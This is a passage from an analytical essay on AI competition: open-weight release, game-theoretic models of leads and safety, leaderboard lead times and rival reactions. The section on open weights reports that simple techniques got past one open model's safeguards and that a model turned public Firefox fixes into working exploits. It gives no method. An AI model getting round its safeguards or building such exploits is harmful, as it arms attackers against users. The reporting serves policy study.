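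Copying a leader's answers, known as distillation, may also give a follower good scores without all the ability those scores suggest. Interconnects finds closed models more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores. Distillation could explain this difference if it mostly transfers skill at familiar tasks, but so could heavy tuning to public benchmarks.

If distillation saves a lot of time, a joint pause might last longer than the measured lag suggests. Followers would soon learn all they could from the existing models, and would then have to make further progress themselves.

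### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over users and can no longer repair a weak safeguard for everyone at once. An outside researcher who finds a flaw in an open model can fix one copy and publish the fix, but cannot make anyone else install it.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps only a little. AISI warns that people with the weights can often undo it easily. The safeguards on recent open models are weak even before anyone tampers with them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused when asked to build working attacks in a test environment. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals on the offensive cyber and sensitive biology tasks it tried. Fasano and colleagues report that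 simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude.

The last result comes from a competitor, but independent research is also concerning. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could cheaply turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. This supports Bostrom's fear that a large group of near-equals would include somebody willing to release a dangerous system without adequate safeguards.

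Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models some months to prepare before attackers have anything comparable. A frontier lab that published its best weights immediately would remove that preparation time. The organisations that Anthropic left out would get the model sooner, but so would anyone who wanted to attack them.

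The benefit to safety research also depends on what outsiders already have. Researchers can take apart GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro today, so publishing a frontier lab's newest model would mainly let them study the latest capabilities a few months earlier. This could matter a lot if a dangerous behaviour first appeared in that model. But a lab could provide much of the same benefit by letting selected researchers examine the weights on its own computers, and it could end their access at any time. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, an early study of the question, also explored other ways to gain the benefits of open release. Supporters of open release would object that the lab would still choose who can study the model.

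A lab could instead publish each model once open rivals have matched it. Researchers everywhere could then study a model from a leading lab, and the lab would give up almost none of its lead. But this would not help people who need the newest capabilities and cannot get them. The lab would also have to decide when to publish based on how dangerous the model is, not just how old it is. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after another company has published a similar one.

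## What formal models say about leads and caution

In 2013, Bostrom and two colleagues published a mathematical model of his fear that a leader with close rivals cannot be careful without losing its lead. Economists have since built models in which companies also choose how fast to go. The models reach different conclusions about whether a longer lead makes a company more careful, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions. None of them can predict what a real lab will do, but they are useful because their assumptions are explicit, so a reader can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

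### A race in which the lead is a matter of luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

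A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team dislikes another's win. A team does not care who builds the AI when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap D. The gap has the same units as safety, so with D = 0.2 the leader can be up to 0.2 safer than its rival and still win. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival has two sensible options:

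- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the rival, so the rival expects s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader by lowering its own safety to just below s − D. It then wins, and expects almost s − D.

Undercutting pays if s − D is larger than s(1 − e), which simplifies to es > D. The leader can therefore keep its rival from undercutting only if its own safety is no higher than

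s = D / e

and if D is at least as large as e, it can afford complete safety. This matches the formula in the paper.

With enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.2 allows safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. A gap of 0.4 allows safety of 0.8, which lowers the risk to 20%. A leader with the smaller gap cannot reduce the risk by being more careful. If it chose safety of 0.6, its rival would expect a payoff of 0.3 from letting it win and almost 0.4 from undercutting it on safety. The rival would therefore undercut, and the risk would be slightly above 60%.

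This is good support for the idea that a lab with a long lead will be more careful. It does not require the leader to have better motives, because every team in the model has the same ones. But enmity matters as much as the gap. If the leader doubles its gap from 0.2 to 0.4 in a way that also doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk stays at 60%. So Zarkesh's complaint about Anthropic's distrust of its competitors matters even to someone who accepts the formula.

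Armstrong and colleagues also compare races in which teams know different amounts. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability decides most races, so a team gains little by reducing safety precautions. The table shows the average risk of disaster for two teams, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
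|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team in that position has an even chance of winning, and giving up a little safety raises that chance only slightly. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to do the same to stay ahead. When everyone knows the capabilities, races with a large gap are still safe, but the average risk also includes all the close races. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the first row becomes 67%.

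In the model, luck sets the gap between labs before any of them makes a choice, and a lab can go faster only by being less safe. The formula therefore describes what a leader would do with a lead it already had, but it cannot show whether a lab should race for one. To decide that, a lab also needs to know whether its rivals would speed up in response.

### When companies choose how fast to go

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which each firm chooses how to divide limited resources between getting to AGI first and making it safe. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in "doom" when it arrives.

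When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it might as well take part and hope to win. This may be why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it.

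The result counts against founding another lab, but a careful newcomer could still do some good if its rivals believed in its caution. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors slow down too. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can invest more in both speed and safety. The firms decide only once, however, so none of them is ever ahead with time to spare.

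Texas A&M economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the harm from racing. In the model, three identical labs pass through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research throughout the period. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

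Going slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the labs to dangerous models for longer. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value for all of them. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

| How the labs set their pace | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
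|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing lab has more to lose from a delay than labs under a common rule, and it counts less of the benefit. Under a common rule, another month of delay only postpones the labs' profits. Gan sets this loss at 0.25%, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard by at least that much. A racing lab takes account of only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, which triples the threshold to 0.75%. It would also lose some of its chance at the prize, which adds another 7.5%. It therefore accepts the delay only if a month reduces the hazard by about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold under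 a common rule.

The first row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that labs would put half their computing power into research, and then calculated how much the prize must depend on speed for them to race that hard. The model is therefore not evidence that real labs are racing for a prize. If the risk from racing is 25%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the gain is much smaller. The other rows depend just as heavily on the assumption that safety knowledge accumulates at a steady rate for years.

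The calculation also applies to some critics' proposal that a careful lab stop alone. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That drop of 18 percentage points is roughly a quarter of what the common rule achieves. It would still be a lot for one company to accomplish, but the company would give up most of its chance at the prize.

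Making every lab spend more on safety helps less than one might expect, because racing labs then feel able to go faster. If the safety share rises from 5% to 25%, they put all their remaining computing power into research, and the risk falls only to 54%. It would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited speed. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

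Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its capabilities research immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. Bostrom feared that openness would instead leave more labs close together and make them race harder. Both can be right, because labs that are nearly level still have reason to race if a burst of effort can put one ahead, and Gan's ideal version of openness prevents any lab from getting ahead. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

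Each lab in this model has to keep the same research share from start to finish. It cannot race ahead and then stop, so the calculation does not test the plan of using a lead to work on safety.

### Leaders that slow down and leaders that do not

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed whenever they like, from a full pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which could stand for progress in alignment research, rises steadily at a fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm goes above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time.

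Each firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink as its rival advances, at a smaller rate β. In one of the paper's examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half. Suppose for simplicity that the hazard above the threshold is constant. Two comparisons then decide what happens:

- If both firms race instead of keeping to the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. Both would be better off pacing together if the hazard is higher than this.
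- If the rival races whatever happens, a leader that slows to the threshold gives up (1 − g)α, or 1. It does not save the cost of its rival's progress, because the rival advances anyway. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher than 1.

Below 0.5, the firms never sustain joint pacing. Above 1, they don't race forever, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing to the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slowed. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

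The paper works through a case in this middle range, where a leader at the safety threshold is slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will slow down once it draws level, the leader slows and both remain safe. If the rival will keep racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from slowing for a while and 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races for a gain of only 1.5%. In this range, persuading a rival that one will respond in kind could matter more than being ahead of it.

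The paper's proofs show that a longer lead can make a leader race when it would otherwise have paused, but never the reverse. A leader that pauses is waiting for its rival to catch up so that both can keep to the threshold from then on. The further behind the rival is, the longer this takes and the more profit the leader gives up. A leader at the threshold slows down regardless of the size of its lead only if the hazard is above the higher figure.

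*Racing to the Precipice* found the reverse, that the leader could use its lead to take precautions and still win. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, so a lead brings in extra profit for as long as it lasts, and the leader can be careful only by letting it shrink. Safety also improves at the same rate whatever the leader does, so a lab cannot use its lead to get more safety research done.

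*Racing to Ruin*, written two months earlier by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), reached a different result. In its model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Danger comes only from developing the technology further, so a firm that stops can safely go on selling what it has. Once one firm has stopped, the other continues until the growing risk outweighs the extra profit. The model assumes that a firm gains at least as much from further progress when its rival is more advanced. If the rival stopped at a less advanced point, the remaining firm therefore stops sooner or at the same point as it otherwise would. Longer leads are associated with more caution in this model because the rival can never catch up.

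### What rivals can see

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about other teams raised the risk, but both newer models mostly favour openness about what labs are doing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information shows teams who is ahead before each makes its only choice. In the newer models, a firm can use it to see whether its rival has slowed or sped up, and respond.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If each sees this at once, both stop before the technology passes a definite point. If the news arrives late, each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If it arrives very late, the firms might never stop, which would make disaster certain. Fudenberg and Koh also find that when trust is low, so that each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, every equilibrium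 ends in disaster.

Faster news does not always help, though. At middling levels of trust, it can leave each firm with so little to lose by waiting for the other that neither is willing to go first. Irving's proposal that a frontier lab should pause and then invite others to join is meant to get around this problem, but it requires a lab that will accept the disadvantage of pausing first.

Unreleased models cause a similar difficulty. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals see a firm's new model only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm can therefore break an understanding to pace development, and race undetected until it deploys the first model built at the faster rate. If the safety threshold rises at half of full speed and the delay is four months, the firm that cheats gains a lasting lead worth two months of full-speed progress. When the hazard is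 moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs let outside evaluators such as METR track their internal progress. An evaluator might confirm to rivals that a lab had slowed down without revealing exactly how far ahead it was. Rivals would then have the information that helps in the newer models, but not all of the information that does harm in the older one.

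### An experiment with people who fell behind

Firms in these models calculate perfectly, unlike people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology.

In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and always earned more that round. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split them.

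A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked losing all their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People in the 90% group did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than people in the 60% group, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The findings about position come from analyses the researchers chose afterwards, so those findings are more likely to be flukes.

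The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of that participant choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe. Position had a smaller effect. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind raised a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. Someone who chose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 57% of the time when one step behind.

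The evidence for this second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The result is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what the participant did in the first round. If a participant had chosen Unsafe in the previous round and the rival had chosen Safe, the estimates point the other way, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

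The game also leaves out harm to others, the most important feature of the other models, since an unsafe winner harmed only themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among the study's limits, along with the short, simplified race and its fixed level of competition. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin everyone, or less careful if somebody else would share the harm.

If the finding about position holds for AI companies, it complicates the case for a long lead. The leader might take more care while the labs behind it took more risks to catch up. In *Racing to the Precipice* this would not matter, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In Gan's model any lab can cause one, so the leader's care might not offset the risks its followers take.

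### Assumptions that decide the answer

A longer lead encourages more caution if the leader can be careful and still finish first. This is plausible if there is a finish line, such as the first AI powerful enough to settle who stays ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield doubted that there is one. If they are right, a lead is more like a stream of income, and a lab with a longer lead has more to lose by slowing down.

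What rivals do while the leader waits also matters. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes players who can build a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Players gain understanding partly by chance, so one who starts behind may overtake the leader. Waiting makes the technology safer for whoever builds it, but that may be a rival rather than the leader.

A lab may lose its reason to wait if it thinks its own restraint doesn't affect the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first, the option to delay has no value as a hedge, because the lab would suffer just as much from a rival's disaster. People who want a careful lab in front have to reject this assumption, since they think the risk depends on who builds the technology. A lab that agrees with them has a reason to be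 careful, but also a stronger reason to want to win.

The newer models of speed also leave out a central premise of the lead-time argument, that researchers get more safety work done once they have the most advanced AI model. The safety threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* rises at a fixed rate. Gan's equations allow safety research to speed up as AI models improve, but the calculations hold its productivity constant. So neither includes the multiplier k from the break-even sum.

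Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety makes firms more willing to pace. The results could change considerably if that progress came only from working with a very advanced model. In that case, a lab would have a reason to race until it had such a model and then slow down, as supporters of the lead-time argument recommend. Whether this worked would depend on how many months the lab had before its rivals caught up and how much its researchers could do in that time.

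## How long leads last and whether new models speed rivals up

Amodei estimates that the leading US labs are usually a few months apart, and public test results allow a rough check on this. Those results are much less useful for judging whether releasing a model speeds rivals up, because nobody can observe how fast the rivals would have moved if the lab had held it back.

### How often first place changes hands

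GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 later leaders up to June 2026, which stayed in first place for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

A lab can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models, because its leading model often loses first place to another model from the same lab. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, lost first place to o1. The table shows how long each company stayed in first place, based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates as of September 2026.

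| Company in first place | Model that took first place | Date | Weeks on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 50 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 12 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 28 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 2 to 3 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 31 |
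| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 26 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | At least 9 |

First place passed from one company to another nine times in a little over three years. Globaia, a website that charts a later version of the index, counts 12 changes. OpenAI held first place for about 86% of the time up to June 2026, while Google's two periods there lasted less than four weeks each.

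Lead time depends on when a rival matches a particular model, so it can differ from time in first place. OpenAI stayed on top for most of 2025 partly by releasing new models before anyone had matched its old ones. Across the record-holders from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median time until another company released a model that scored at least as high was 96 days, and it was almost the same for those released since the start of 2025. Amodei's estimate and the three-month lead in most rows of the break-even table therefore look about right for released models.

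Individual leads are much less certain than the median. By these scores, nobody matched o3 for seven months, but xAI's Grok 4 came within a fifth of a point after 12 weeks. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds new tests. In its July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, but in the September scores Fable 5 led from the day of its release.

The same scores show how far apart the companies were at a given time. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point gap equals about 26 days of progress. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI trailed Anthropic by less than a point, or about three weeks. Google was more than four months behind Anthropic, xAI about five and a half, and Meta a little over six.

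Other rankings often differ on who is ahead. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google led that index by four points in February 2026, but the same model never led Epoch AI's. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model, while Epoch AI found almost no difference between it and GPT-5.5 Pro. The Arena leaderboard ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives its scores for March: Anthropic 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On Arena's chess-style scale, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. OpenAI was first on Epoch AI's index at the time.

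### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

The best-known case of a rival catching up involves reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 on 17 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's report, R1 briefly matched the best US model in February 2025.

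DeepSeek looks slightly further behind on Epoch AI's scores. R1 scored 139.7, well above o1-preview's 135.8 but three points below o1's 142.7. DeepSeek had therefore passed OpenAI's preview in a little over four months but was still about 11 weeks of progress behind the finished model. An improved R1 in May 2025 still scored below o1. DeepSeek passed o1 only in late September, more than nine months after o1's release. Google had taken about three and a half months to pass it, Anthropic five and xAI nearly seven.

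A careful lab that plans to use its lead for safety work should consider two delays. Its rivals may reproduce a new method within a few months of learning that it works, but need much longer to match the best model built with it. Which delay matters depends on whether the first crude version is already dangerous or only a refined one is.

Comparing R1 with o1 in January 2025 also made R1 look closer to OpenAI's best work than it was, because OpenAI had already announced a better model, o3, on 20 December 2024. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April scored seven points more than R1, which is about six months of progress, though OpenAI may have improved the model after announcing it.

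### What public rankings miss

Rankings cover only released models, so they can give the wrong start and end dates for a lead. For example, OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for launch since early August 2022, almost 19 months before Claude 3 Opus narrowly outscored it. Anthropic must also have finished Opus some time before releasing it, so the true lead was probably somewhat shorter than 19 months.

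The table may also have the wrong company in first place for part of 2026, because Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February. Epoch AI lists an early version of that model without a score. Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis calls the first public model of the Mythos class, took first place when it came out in June. If Mythos Preview was about as strong as Fable 5, Anthropic may have been ahead for some of the last 15 weeks of OpenAI's time in first place, unless OpenAI had an equally good model that it had not released.

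Google's recent recovery shows why this matters to a lab considering a slowdown. Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among all labs on 4 September 2026, then announced on 30 September that Gemini 4 Argon had put Google back among the top three. Google almost certainly did not make all that progress in 26 days, so it must have had much of the new model's ability while it was ranked seventh. A lab that had started a three-month pause in early September because Google seemed far behind would have badly misjudged how much time it had.

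### Leads when AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement could make leads longer or shorter, depending on who gets to use the AI that does the research. Suppose a certain model doubles the speed of research at any lab that has it, and Alder, the invented lab four months ahead of Birch, builds it in January. By May, Alder has made eight months' worth of ordinary progress, which doubles its lead in capability. But Birch builds the same model in May and covers those eight months of progress in four, so Alder's lead time is still four months.

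Two changes to the example alter the lead:

- If Alder puts the model on sale in January and Birch uses it for research, both labs speed up at once. Birch makes up its four months in two, so Alder's lead is halved.
- If Alder keeps the model to itself and has more chips to run it on, its research might go three times as fast. By May it has made a year's worth of progress, which Birch needs six months to cover, and the lead goes on growing.

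A lab that wants a long lead therefore has good reason to use its best model internally before selling access, which would make the lead harder for outsiders to see. A shorter lead can still allow the same amount of safety work, since two months at double speed could achieve as much as four at the ordinary pace. This requires safety research to speed up as much as other AI research, and the staff who check it to keep up.

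Progress has sped up without giving anyone a long lead. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since. Leads have been much shorter than GPT-4's was. We would expect this if most of the speedup is available to everyone, but leads would have shortened anyway because there are more strong competitors than in 2023.

### What forecasters expected from GPT-4

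Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked whether the release would make its rivals hurry. Its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and makes advanced AI arrive sooner. OpenAI asked people with good records in forecasting competitions how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

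The forecasters predicted that several changes would help, including publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 and delaying its release by six months beyond the time OpenAI had already spent on safety work. OpenAI added that quiet publicity had had a limited effect in recent releases, especially when a model offered the public something new and easy to use. It did not name those releases, but ChatGPT, which became famous within weeks of a modest launch, fits the description.

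In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed factors that could add to acceleration, such as government innovation policies and scientists passing on practical know-how.

The forecasts support the critics' view that a release can speed up a race, and OpenAI took the possibility seriously enough to pay for a study. However, the card does not give the size of any predicted effect, so delaying release by a further six months might have slowed rivals by half a year or by a week. OpenAI called its method experimental. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without the further delay, so nobody can check what the delay would have done.

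### How rivals have reacted

A company can respond to a rival's model by launching a product sooner, but this brings more dangerous AI closer only if the company also speeds up its research or spends more on it.

Google responded quickly to ChatGPT, but its models took much longer to catch up with OpenAI's. Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the press reported a "code red" at Google, and by March 2023 the public could try Google's own chatbot, Bard. On Epoch AI's index, the largest version of PaLM 2 scored 114.7 in May 2023 and Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 116.9 that December, against 126.2 for GPT-4. The first Google model on the list to pass GPT-4 was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, though the list leaves out Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger model from earlier that year. ChatGPT clearly changed Google's products and probably changed its research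 too, but one cannot tell from these scores when Google would have passed GPT-4 if ChatGPT had not been released.

OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 even faster. Google took first place with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, the press reported a "code red" at OpenAI, and GPT-5.2 retook first place 23 days later. A lab cannot plan, train and test a frontier model in that time, so OpenAI must have had most of GPT-5.2 already. Gemini 3 could have affected little beyond the model's release date and final adjustments. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1, almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models.

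Google provides the clearest evidence of a change in research. According to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), the company had moved researchers' time and computing power to coding since the start of 2026. By April it had a coding "strike team", with co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved. In a memo, Brin urged the company to close its gap in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), and he told staff that better coding was a step towards AI that improves itself. If competitors' success prompted this shift, it pushed Google towards the kind of research that critics of racing fear most.

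Google did not obviously progress faster as a result, at least by the time of Fortune's September article. It was releasing its smaller Flash models more often, but not its flagship Pro models. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored slightly lower in July than Gemini 3.5 Flash had in May, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained three points in August. Gemini 4 Argon followed at the end of September. The work on coding may have contributed to it, but Google would have been training a new flagship anyway.

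Spending has changed more than anything else. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. It reached $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI projects $770 billion for the whole year. Chips and data centres speed up research for several years after they are bought, so a release that persuades investors to fund them could accelerate AI more than one that prompts a rival to rush its own chatbot to market. But the spending also reflects customer demand, rising share prices and every other model released in the past three years, and nobody knows how much of it GPT-4 caused.

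Capability scores are too imprecise to show whether one lab's release speeds up its rivals. If a release brought the whole field forward by a month, the best score would be about 1.2 points higher than otherwise, but Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro alone is six points wide, equal to five months of progress. One acceleration does stand out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, well over a year after ChatGPT's release, and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Money that ChatGPT attracted might have taken that long to have an effect, or the reasoning method might have worked just as well without that money.

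### Whether one more competitor matters

Karnofsky argued that labs in a crowded field feel pressure whatever any one of them does. He also doubted that a later ChatGPT would have delayed AI development much. He argued that research would have continued, mostly at companies that already had enough money to go about as fast as they could, and that GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it arrived. If investors respond mainly to how good the best AI is, they would have put in about the same money a few months later. If they need time to react to the excitement, ChatGPT's earlier release brought the money forward. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was in between, and pointed out that a later ChatGPT would also have delayed politicians' interest in AI.

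The argument that one more lab adds little pressure in a crowded field is stronger for some labs than for others. In 2023 the frontier was hardly crowded, since nobody matched GPT-4 for almost a year. In August 2026 several companies were four to six months behind the leader, and if one of them had never existed, the leaders would have felt nearly the same pressure. But without Anthropic, OpenAI would have been nearly four months ahead of its closest competitor, China's Moonshot, instead of three weeks behind Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's staff and money would have gone to other labs, which might have closed part of that gap. OpenAI would probably still have had more room to slow down, though it might not have done so.

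### Whether early progress slows later progress

Grace conceded that a push today may use up progress that would otherwise have come later. This could happen because spending on hardware is limited, and because a lab that finds an easy improvement leaves one fewer for others to find next year. A push that makes today's AI look a year more advanced might therefore bring dangerous AI forward by only six months.

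This could even be a good trade if safety research achieves enough more with stronger models. Suppose a push brings current capabilities forward by a year, and a share s of that year carries through to the date when dangerous AI arrives. Researchers lose one year of work with weak models but gain 1 − s years with strong ones. If a year with strong models is worth v years with weak ones, they come out ahead when

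v(1 − s) > 1

If s is 0.5, a year with strong models has to be worth more than two years with weak ones, which is quite plausible. If s is 0.9, it has to be worth more than ten years with weak ones.

The value of s probably rises as dangerous AI gets closer, because progress has less time to slow down again. The argument is therefore a better defence of what labs did in 2020 than of what they do now. Recursive self-improvement weakens it further, because if each model helps to build the next, an early gain speeds up later progress and s could even be more than one.

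The record since o1 gives the argument little support. OpenAI's first reasoning models raised the best score by more than six points in a single step. If they had mostly used up easy gains, progress should have slowed afterwards, but the best score kept rising at the new, faster rate until at least June 2026. With a later start, the field might have caught up even faster and reached the same point by now. But o1 may have accelerated the field only modestly for another reason. DeepSeek built R1, a strong reasoning model, four months after seeing o1-preview, so somebody might soon have found the method without OpenAI.

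### Data that would isolate one lab's effect

To measure properly how much a new model speeds rivals up, researchers would need to know what plans the rivals had before seeing it. The most useful records would be rivals' dated plans for training runs, releases, hiring and computing budgets, from just before the model's release and from a few months after it. Researchers would also need to know when labs finished their own models, to avoid mistaking an early release for faster research. Labs keep nearly all of this information secret.

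Some substitutes are public. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, and data on AI companies' revenue, funding, staff and computing power. Researchers could check whether a company's hiring or spending rises above its earlier trend after a competitor does unexpectedly well. They would need to focus on surprises because companies prepare for releases they see coming. But the lead changes about every seven weeks, so researchers would often struggle to tell which release a company was responding to.

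A lab could also repeat OpenAI's forecasting exercise in a form that people can check. Before a release, forecasters would predict when rivals' next models will come out and how much rivals will spend, both if the release goes ahead and if it is delayed by six months. The lab would publish both sets of forecasts, and anyone could later score the set that applied. If the forecasters did well on several releases, their estimates of a delay's effect would deserve some trust.

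Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run from November to January is a rare case of a leading lab slowing down. If OpenAI and Google disclosed when they started their own runs, and whether they changed those dates after 30 November, outsiders could see whether the delay led them to slow down, keep to their plans or try to overtake Anthropic. One case would not prove much, especially since Anthropic also asked everyone else to slow down when it announced the delay.

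## Models that labs held back: GPT-2, GPT-4, Claude and Mythos

Labs have rarely delayed training a model, but they have several times finished one and kept it from the public for months. OpenAI and Anthropic have each done this at least twice.

| Model | Developer had it | General release | Delay | Main work during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months | Studying misuse, bias and ways to detect AI text |
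| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months | Outside testing, and training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Claude, first version | Spring 2022 | By March 2023 | Up to a year | Safety research |
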